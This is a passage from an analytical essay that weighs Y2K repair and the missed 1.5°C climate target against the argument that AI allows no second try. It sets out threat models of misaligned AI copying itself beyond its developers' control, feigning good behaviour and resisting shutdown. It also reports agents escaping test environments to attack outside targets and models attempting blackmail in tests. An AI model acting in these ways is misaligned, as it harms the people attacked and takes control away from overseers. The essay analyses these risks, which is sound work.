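The recorded repair times are probably too short. A firm whose computers stayed broken for a month had no reason to announce it, and 32 countries reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center even though reliable news services had found many in those countries.

One of the worst Y2K failures was also among the hardest to notice. In January 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate the chance that a baby would have Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the fault until May, by which time it had given 154 women wrong results. Two abortions followed from the errors, and four women whom the test had put at low risk had babies with Down's syndrome. Even when a problem is mostly a step, later repairs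 can't undo some of the harm, and they can't begin until someone notices the fault.

### The missed limit of 1.5°C

Governments have in effect missed the climate deadline, although warming has not quite reached 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a yearly Emissions Gap Report, which compares countries' climate pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris Agreement's goals. The October 2026 edition, "The point of return", concluded that the world could no longer hold warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot. Limited overshoot means exceeding the limit by less than 0.1°C and later returning below it. Even on the lowest path still available, warming peaks at around 1.7 to 1.8°C mid-century, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

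UNEP now measures the emissions gap against that path. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a climate blog's repost of UNEP's executive summary, gives the path a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. To follow it, countries would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their current pledges, if carried out in full, would cut emissions by 5 to 8% by 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035.

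Changing the path also shrank the gap between it and countries' pledges. Even if countries met their most ambitious pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 16 billion tonnes above the new path, counting other gases as the equivalent amount of CO2. They would be 25 billion tonnes above the path UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that cuts had started in 2020. The gap therefore shrank by 9 billion tonnes without anyone cutting emissions. UNEP had good reason to drop a path that nobody could follow any longer, but the change is close to the extended deadline that Asayama and his co-authors feared.

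The new path also requires emissions to fall faster, by an average of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with 5.0% a year from 2019 to 2030 under the old benchmark. It assumes that strict cuts started in 2025, but emissions hardly changed that year. UNEP accepts that this path will also become unachievable if the cuts do not happen.

### Why each fraction of a degree matters

Heat shows why each increment of warming does more harm than the last. Suppose that 2 summer days in 100 are dangerously hot in some city, and that daily temperatures follow a bell curve. If the climate warms enough to shift the whole curve by half a standard deviation, about 6 days in 100 will be dangerous. Another shift of the same size brings the number to about 15, so the second shift adds about 9 dangerous days where the first added about 4. Each increment also pushes more crops, buildings and hospitals beyond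 the conditions people planned them for.

Some losses, most plainly deaths, are permanent whatever happens to the temperature later. McNally, in *Dangerous overshoot of 1.5°C warming threshold must be limited*, gives an estimate of about 2,700 deaths in England and Wales from the heatwaves of May and June 2026. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues, 2022) studied when more than 30,000 species would face dangerous temperatures if warming passed 2°C and then came back down. It found that the danger would arrive suddenly but recede gradually. An ecosystem that collapses in the meantime may not recover when temperatures fall.

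The sea responds so slowly that it will keep rising for centuries even if the air cools. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the sea would rise by about 80 cm by 2300 without any overshoot, and that each century spent above 1.5°C would add about 40 cm. Fifty years would therefore add about 20 cm if the relationship is linear, though the paper warns that it may not be. Much smaller rises matter for low islands. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* cites a projection that the 5 to 10 cm rise expected by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific.

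The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets may also each have a threshold of warming beyond which they would keep shrinking even if the world cooled somewhat. Scientists don't know exactly where those thresholds are, but a longer or higher overshoot makes crossing one more likely.

### Why removing CO2 may not bring the old climate back

Taking CO2 out of the air should lower the global average temperature by roughly as much as adding it raised it, but the quantities are enormous. With a TCRE of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, reversing 0.1°C of overshoot means removing about 220 billion tonnes, or about five years of current emissions. UNEP's lowest path needs about 320 billion tonnes of removal this century. Methods other than planting forests remove only about 2 million tonnes a year, by the figure Schleussner and colleagues use. At that rate, they would take 160,000 years to remove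 320 billion tonnes. Forests can remove some of the CO2, but they need land, and a fire can release the carbon again.

Nobody can be sure in advance how much CO2 removal will be enough. Schleussner and colleagues took an emissions path designed to keep peak warming close to 1.5°C, with no later cooling needed, and ran it through 2,237 versions of a simple climate model, each consistent with what scientists know. Warming stayed below 1.5°C in many versions. But in a quarter of all versions, the planet warmed more in response to CO2 than in the median version, and people would have to remove at least 400 billion tonnes of CO2 to be back at 1.5°C in 2100. An overshoot planned at 0.2 or 0.3°C could therefore turn out much larger, and the capacity to remove enough CO2 might not exist.

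Even if the average global temperature comes back down, the climate in a particular place may not return to what it was. In the two detailed models that Schleussner and colleagues examined, the Atlantic currents that warm north-western Europe lagged behind the global temperature, so regional climates differed for a century or more from those of a world that had never overshot. Rainfall in Norway and Brazil, for example, could still differ from what farmers there remember after warming had returned to 1.5°C.

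Late action on climate change keeps much of its value. Five more years of emissions at the current level raise the peak temperature by around 0.1°C, and governments can prevent that rise whether or not they prevented earlier ones. Cooling after the peak would also help. Schleussner and colleagues' central estimate is that letting temperatures fall slowly, instead of holding them at the peak, would avoid about 40 cm of sea-level rise by 2300. Harm to the world as a whole therefore doesn't jump suddenly at 1.5°C, though harm to a particular reef or island may.

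### The argument that AI allows no second try

Many people who worry about AI believe that it has a point of no return. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make one of the starkest versions of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In outline, the argument is this:

1. While AI systems are weaker than the people who oversee them, developers can survive their mistakes. They notice a fault, switch the model off and train it again.
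2. At some level of capability, a system could prevent that. It might copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, or behave well until they are no longer able to stop it.
3. A misaligned system would have a reason to do so, because almost any goal is harder to reach after people have switched the system off or given it a different goal.
4. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on systems below that level. The first system above it differs from all the others in the respect that matters most.
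5. The methods therefore have to work the first time that people's lives depend on them.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. Controllers can often repair a probe by radio. But in 1982 a small error in a command made the Viking 1 lander on Mars point its antenna away from Earth, so controllers could no longer reach it to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a misaligned superintelligence would deliberately prevent anyone from correcting it. They conclude that nobody should build one with anything like current methods, and they want governments to ban it.

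The argument doesn't require a hostile system or careless developers. Its second step is the most disputable because it compares a new system with unaided overseers, when they would also have other AI systems, perhaps nearly as capable as the new one. Those systems could help monitor the new one if they were trustworthy, but not if they all had the same fault.

### The case for gradual correction

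Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second step. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI tools. They also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a highly capable model has little power if nobody has connected it to a bank account or a power station, and that organisations will extend its access slowly. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers.

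Slow adoption gives people time to correct failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar protection for AI. A system should fall back to a safe state when it malfunctions and have access only to what its task requires, and people should be able to reverse its actions.

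Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. For example, an AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data everywhere at once, and its maker's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss. They see this as a reason to stop any one company or system from controlling so much.

The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals take years to approve a prediction tool, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. That July, the social network X released a poorly tested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X took it down but soon restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

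The group also disputes that the outside world sets a strict limit on how fast AI can learn. Developers of self-driving cars needed two decades, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may be due more to how inefficiently current AI learns than to the difficulty of driving. The group's argument also doesn't require AI to improve in a sudden jump. Gradual progress could still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

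Its strongest point is that AI companies can adopt their own models at once, so Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity has little bearing on them. But Grok is a better example of haste than of irreversible failure, because the company that carelessly released a bad model then switched it off. Fast adoption makes failures more frequent and gives people less time to learn from each one. A failure rules out a second try only if the system can also stop people from switching it off.

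### What the incidents of 2026 can tell us

In 2026, AI agents escaped from environments that companies had built to test them. The best-known case is the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and other outsiders. It is good evidence that containment can fail at a leading company. Because the attack did little damage, it is also evidence that people can currently recover from such a failure. OpenAI later delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, which is the kind of learning from accidents that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

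The attack hardly helps to settle their dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, because both sides predicted that people would recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to be able to recover from AI failures in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same for systems that are still weaker than their overseers. If Strom is right that the agents did what they were told, the incident also didn't test whether people can stop a system that is trying to keep going. Somebody noticed this attack, but an agent that left quietly and did no visible damage would be harder to find, as the Sheffield fault was.

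Companies could learn more by recording three facts about every incident: how long the agents were loose before anyone noticed, how long it took to stop them, and whether they did anything to make stopping them harder. If those times grew with each generation of models, that would be a reason to think mistakes were becoming harder to correct. If they fell, Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger, though only for systems as capable as those in the incidents.

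People might recover even from a much worse incident. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it is about what the whole world spent on Y2K, and people could rebuild. The loss would be permanent only if the agents also survived every attempt to remove them, or killed the people making the attempts.

### What the word "before" assumes

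The race framing requires researchers to finish alignment before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. If the harm from misaligned AI rose in a single step and then stayed level, finishing two years late would mean two years of damaging accidents. If the harm followed a steepening slope, the second year would be worse than the first, and there would be good reason to hurry. In both cases, alignment would still be well worth having when it arrived. It would be worthless only if AI had already passed a point of no return. Insisting that alignment must come first therefore requires an argument for irreversible loss, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, and not just a chart of rising capability.

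A person can doubt that there is a point of no return and still want to finish alignment before one could arrive. Suppose they think there is a 25% chance that one exists. If it doesn't, alignment on time prevents 100 units of harm, and alignment two years late prevents 80. If it does, alignment on time prevents 1,000 units and late alignment prevents none.

1. Finishing on time prevents 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 325 units on average.
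2. Finishing two years late prevents 0.75 × 80 = 60 units, or about 18% as much.

Most of the value depends on finishing early, although this person thinks a late finish would probably still work. The result is sensitive to the 25% figure, and nobody has a tested estimate of it. If it were 1%, finishing late would keep about 73% of the value, and companies would have a much stronger case for relying on backups, shutdown procedures and quick repairs.

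## Judging afterwards whether the effort was needed

Even when people finish in time and no disaster follows, they may keep arguing about whether one was ever coming. Under what is called the preparedness paradox, successful prevention can look unnecessary because it leaves little visible harm. The journalist Farhad Manjoo said in an interview with WNYC Studios that whoever solves a problem like Y2K, global warming or a flu epidemic can be told there was no problem to begin with.

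The paradox explains why a necessary effort can look wasted, but it doesn't show that any particular effort was necessary. A consultant who sold useless Y2K repairs could also have cited the lack of major failures in January 2000 as proof that they worked.

### Two readings of the quiet New Year

Thomas holds that repair prevented serious failures, and his main evidence is the faults people found beforehand. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired in response to an attack. The US Coast Guard found errors that would have made ships lose their steering. BP's exploration business told its consultants that finding one error on its oil platforms had justified its whole Y2K programme. Thomas admits that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell things and partly because managers would not have acted without some alarm.

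He also describes an accident that shows how useful a warning could be, although it was caused by a leap year rather than by two-digit years. On 31 December 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366. The software could not handle the resulting zero, so the plant shut down immediately and some of its equipment was damaged. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand.

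The Australian economist John Quiggin disagrees, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. The official estimate for Australia was A$12 billion, which he suspects was too high. He accepts that repairs prevented some fairly minor problems and that a few systems, such as aircraft navigation, needed thorough work in advance. For everything else he would have chosen "fix on failure", waiting for a fault to appear and then correcting it, as programmers do with most bugs.

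Quiggin was sceptical before the date too, and he had a way to test the forecasts early. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which left a little under twice as many for later. As 1999 went on without reports of any critical system failing, the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was therefore also zero.

This was a good use of a dated forecast, but a lack of reported failures doesn't show that there were none. In surveys before New Year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Quiggin thinks this supports fixing systems only when they fail, since the companies had evidently coped. Repairs also continued throughout 1999, so systems were in better condition in January 2000 than they had been the previous summer.

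By late 1999, both sceptics and people who believed in the repairs expected a quiet New Year in the countries that had made them. They disagreed about the countries that seemed unprepared. In November the British campaign body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. According to The Canberra Times, Australia's Treasury found it puzzling that anyone rated Germany and Japan as high risks. The Treasury and Quiggin, not Taskforce 2000, were right about those countries.

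### Comparing countries

In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), Quiggin calls the lack of trouble in countries that did almost nothing "clear evidence that the risks were overstated". According to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, Britain had spent an estimated £20 billion, and commentators soon cited Italy and Russia as countries that had spent far less. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was.

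The International Y2K Cooperation Center answered this argument with figures from the research firm IDC. In 1999 the United States spent about $34 billion, Italy $2.5 billion and Venezuela $100 million. To allow for differences in the number of computers, the Center divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines. The last column below comes from the Center's preliminary list of failures, published in Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* (2000).

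| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 per telephone line | Failures on the preliminary list |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | $318 | None |
| United States | $195 | Four, including duplicate card charges and faults in unemployment benefits |
| Italy | $97 | One, in court computers |
| Venezuela | $38 | None |
| Bulgaria | $2 | None |

Bulgaria spent less than 1% as much per line as Sweden and did just as well, which appears to support Quiggin, but the failure counts are too poor to support much of a conclusion. The United States has the most entries largely because it had the most computers and many people reporting on them. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, officially reported no incidents despite news of many. The records are inconsistent even for nuclear reactors, which one would expect people to watch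 closely. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, while the Center's list has only faults in the control systems of two Spanish reactors and minor faults at Russian plants.

Under-reporting makes countries look more alike than they were, so it could have hidden a real difference between those that repaired their systems and those that didn't. By itself, it doesn't favour either side.

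Countries also depended on computers to different degrees. Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, argued in *Companies that got away without doing Y2K work were plain lucky* (Guenier, 2000) that developing countries relied less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and he seems right. Guenier argues more convincingly that Italy's large companies and government did work on Y2K but publicized it less. The $97 per line supports him, and a dollar bought much more repair in 1999 than it had in 1996.

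However, the Center's index understates the gap because it covers only 1999. About three-quarters of American spending, which IDC put at $134 billion in total, came earlier, whereas a country that started late would have spent most of its money in 1999. Over the whole effort, the United States probably outspent Italy by well over two to one per line.

Late starters also benefited from repairs made for others. When a supplier corrected its software for an American bank, an Italian bank could install the same version. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget paid for, among other things, overtime that helped to keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over New Year. Quiggin replies that if every device needed its own check, as the consultants had said, late starters could not have benefited much from others' repairs. He adds that if relying on others' repairs worked, Australia should have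 done it too. This second reply is a strong criticism of Australia's policy but not of the worldwide repair effort, because somebody had to pay for the repairs.

Some places did almost nothing and had trouble. A power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its computers, so its staff had to run processes by hand from 1 January. Rwanda's customs service expected to use manual systems until March. Thomas can cite these cases as evidence that unrepaired systems failed, and Quiggin can cite them as evidence that people worked around the failures.

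### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is narrower than the articles' titles suggest. Quiggin agreed, in a reply to readers of his blog twenty-five years after the event, that the repair effort succeeded in big organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. He objects that everyone else had to follow the same procedure. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, and the official advice included checking the microwave ovens.

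One of those readers, who had worked on a Y2K project, explained that people checked so much because a team might test a hundred systems, find nothing, and then find a far-reaching fault in the next one. Fix on failure saves money only if you know beforehand which systems can fail harmlessly.

Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found about three with faults that mattered. Whether such testing saved money could depend on how much each failure would have cost. Suppose, for illustration, that each check cost $500, or $416,000 in all. If each of the three faults would have stopped a production line at a cost of $100,000, waiting would have been cheaper, at $300,000. If each stoppage would have cost $200,000, waiting would have cost $600,000 and checking would have been cheaper. Kraft treated all the controllers as critical because a fault could leave food undercooked, and it would have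 had to destroy any food it was unsure about.

It seems that large organisations needed to repair their core systems, that much of the checking elsewhere was not worth the money, and that nobody knows how the total spending divides between the two.

### Would private firms have wasted the money?

At the last hearing of the US House subcommittee that had graded the agencies, its chairman, Stephen Horn, defended the more than $8 billion of federal spending by comparing it with private spending. According to Computerworld, he said the boards of publicly traded firms would not have let them "squander hundreds of millions of dollars" on repairs they didn't need.

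This assumes that a manager risked more by wasting money on Y2K than by spending too little, but Quiggin thinks spending too little was riskier. A manager who skipped the repairs could expect modest thanks if nothing failed and blame if something did. A jury would probably have little sympathy for a firm that had ignored a well-known fault. A manager who overspent could always say that the repairs had worked.

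A firm's interest can differ from its manager's. Suppose, for example, that a repair costs £1 million and removes a 2% chance of a £10 million failure.

1. For the firm, the repair is worth 2% of £10 million, or £200,000, so it should not pay for it.
2. The manager would get a £5,000 bonus for saving the money, but would lose a job worth £500,000 to him if the system failed.
3. For him, the repair is worth 2% of £500,000, or £10,000. That is more than the bonus, so he recommends it.

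The board might still refuse, but it relies on the manager for the estimate of 2%.

There is some evidence of such pressure. One IT manager told Computerworld that his superiors had reprimanded him for doubting the spending, after which he went back to writing contingency plans. The US Commerce Department's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (1999) expected that firms which had few competitors and could pass on their costs would find out what their rivals were doing and defensively copy it. If they did, heavy spending by a hundred firms is much weaker evidence that the work was needed than a hundred independent judgements would be. Suppliers added to the pressure. Thomas says that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would replace it.

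The sums may also have been too small to get much attention from a board. Guenier puts the average for Britain's top 100 companies at £20 million a year each, a small part of their computing budgets. He concedes that companies perhaps spent too much, but compares the money to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying when the house doesn't burn down. He adds that insurers refused to cover Y2K losses on reasonable terms, although they could have made a lot of money by doing so. Their refusal is better evidence than a consultant's warning because insurers risk their own money. But insurers also refuse risks they can't estimate, or those where all their customers might claim at once.

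Fear of lawsuits can't explain everything either. Quiggin thinks it helped confine the alarm to English-speaking countries. But Sweden, which has no common-law tradition of such lawsuits, spent more per telephone line than the United States, and the Senate committee cites analysts who put Danish and Dutch spending per person level with America's.

Small-business owners are a useful check on Horn's argument because they spend their own money, and many chose to do nothing. But their systems were simpler, so we can't infer from their choice what a bank should have done. Horn's argument shows that boards thought the spending was in their firms' interest, but fear of blame could have led them to think so even if the repairs were worthless.

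### How much a quiet outcome can tell us

Simple arithmetic shows why the dispute has lasted so long. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. "Real danger" means that a country would probably have suffered serious failures if it had repaired nothing and got no help from others' repairs.

| What the country did | Chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real | Chance if it was not | Ratio |
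|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired everything | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Repaired nothing | 0.20 | 0.95 | 4.75 |
| Repaired nothing but inherited others' fixes | 0.80 | 0.95 | about 1.2 |

The ratio is the second probability divided by the first. It measures how strong the evidence from a quiet New Year is against the danger, and a ratio of 1 means a quiet New Year is no evidence at all.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. A quiet New Year in a fully repaired country should lower their estimate only slightly, to about 48%. In a country that repaired nothing, it should lower the estimate to about 17%. But if that country inherited fixes from its suppliers, the estimate should fall only to about 46%.

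Counting more countries helps only if each is a separate test. Three independent countries without repairs would give a ratio of 4.75 × 4.75 × 4.75, or about 107, which is close to conclusive. Three countries that inherited fixes would give about 1.7, and even that is probably too high, since many countries used the same suppliers.

Thomas and Quiggin can therefore agree on every reported failure and still disagree, because Thomas puts Italy's chance of a quiet New Year closer to 0.8 and Quiggin puts it closer to 0.2. A government could have found out who was right by copying a random sample of unrepaired systems, running them past the date on isolated machines and counting how many failed and how badly. Clock tests produced scattered evidence of this kind, but nobody collected it systematically. Companies also had little wish to publicise their work. According to TIME, executives at one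 grocery chain feared embarrassing headlines if the tills failed anyway.

Quiggin complains that the Australian government accounted for its Y2K programme in a 17-page report that didn't try to compare costs and benefits. He wants governments to evaluate preventive programmes afterwards and to officially appoint someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's devil's advocate once argued against proposed saints. This is good advice whether or not the Y2K repairs were needed.

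Success is easier to recognise in climate policy because scientists can calculate much of what would have happened without it. At the TCRE used earlier (0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2), cutting emissions by 100 billion tonnes prevents about 0.045°C of warming. People can still dispute whether a particular policy caused the cut.

### Y2K as an argument against AI concern

Critics of AI warnings still compare them to Y2K. *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026), a commentary dated 8 November, does so in its title. Willies and Strom made the same comparison in August and September.

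The usual reply is that Y2K was a known fault and programmers repaired it. If so, the quiet New Year in 2000 is no reason to expect AI to turn out well if nobody solves alignment. Programmers did repair the core systems, which is enough to refute the argument that AI warnings must be false because the Y2K warnings were false.

The Y2K precedent doesn't show that AI is dangerous, and it should make people who worry about AI a little uncomfortable. Because the Y2K fault was known, a doubter in 1997 could watch a demonstration in which it locked the doors of a car plant. Nobody can arrange such a demonstration for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. The repair was also known, so officials could say with some confidence in late 1999 that little would go wrong, which nobody can yet say about alignment.

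Suppose instead Quiggin is right about nearly all the spending. Then auditors, consultants and governments overestimated a danger together, and people who doubted it had reason to keep quiet. That would justify more suspicion of expert alarm wherever the same incentives exist. AI companies mostly have the opposite incentives. A Y2K consultant earned money by selling repairs, while an AI company earns money by selling models and may lose customers if it delays one for more safety work. Gary Marcus thinks frightening warnings attract investors, which would be a partial exception. But even he doesn't think the companies are spending too much on prevention, the mistake Quiggin's account of incentives would predict.

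The preparedness paradox has already begun to apply to AI. Anthropic's models attempted blackmail in tests in 2025, and Anthropic has since almost eliminated this behavior through training. Somebody who first uses AI in 2030 may never see a model do this, and may well conclude that the tests were scaremongering.

### What to record now

If nothing terrible has happened by the mid-2030s, people will argue about whether the work on AI alignment was needed, as they do about Y2K repair. Developers and forecasters could make that argument easier to settle by keeping three kinds of record.

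The first is predictions with dates. As with Gartner's 35%, they are most useful when they cover events short of the catastrophe. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an 80% chance that by the end of 2028 some company will catch a model secretly sabotaging its research, and a sceptic gives 10%. If the companies search thoroughly and find nothing, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, which is almost as strong as the evidence from a quiet New Year in a country that made no repairs. If they find a case, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by 8 to 1. The forecaster should also state which precautions the prediction assumes, so that a quiet outcome can't be credited later to precautions nobody had mentioned.

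Developers should also record the failures they catch in testing and the number of tests they run. Thomas's impressive list of averted disasters omits how many systems people checked to find them, while Kraft's figures include this. An AI developer can also keep a copy of each model from before its safety training. It could then run that copy through the same tests in isolation to measure how much harm the training had prevented. The copy is the closest AI equivalent to an unrepaired computer, though either result can be misleading if the model recognises the tests.

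Comparing AI developers that took different precautions would be like comparing Italy with the United States on Y2K, and could go wrong in the same ways. Suppose one company reports 30 incidents in 10 million hours of its agents' work, and another reports 6 in 1 million hours. The second has fewer incidents but twice the rate. Its rate may also be higher only because it searches more thoroughly for incidents, so an outside evaluator would have to apply one definition of an incident to both. AI companies also learn each other's fixes by reading the same papers and hiring each other's staff, so a company that spends little on alignment may be safe because of what its rivals published. A useful record would therefore include which methods each company took from others and when.

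Even with good records, some mistakes will be easier to discover than others. If the world had done too little about Y2K, people would have spent 2000 repairing computers and would have reviewed the damage thoroughly. People could also work out later that AI companies had taken more precautions than necessary. But if the companies take too few and the result is an irreversible catastrophe, there may be nobody left to review it. Evidence that precautions are too weak therefore has to come from tests and from accidents that people survive.
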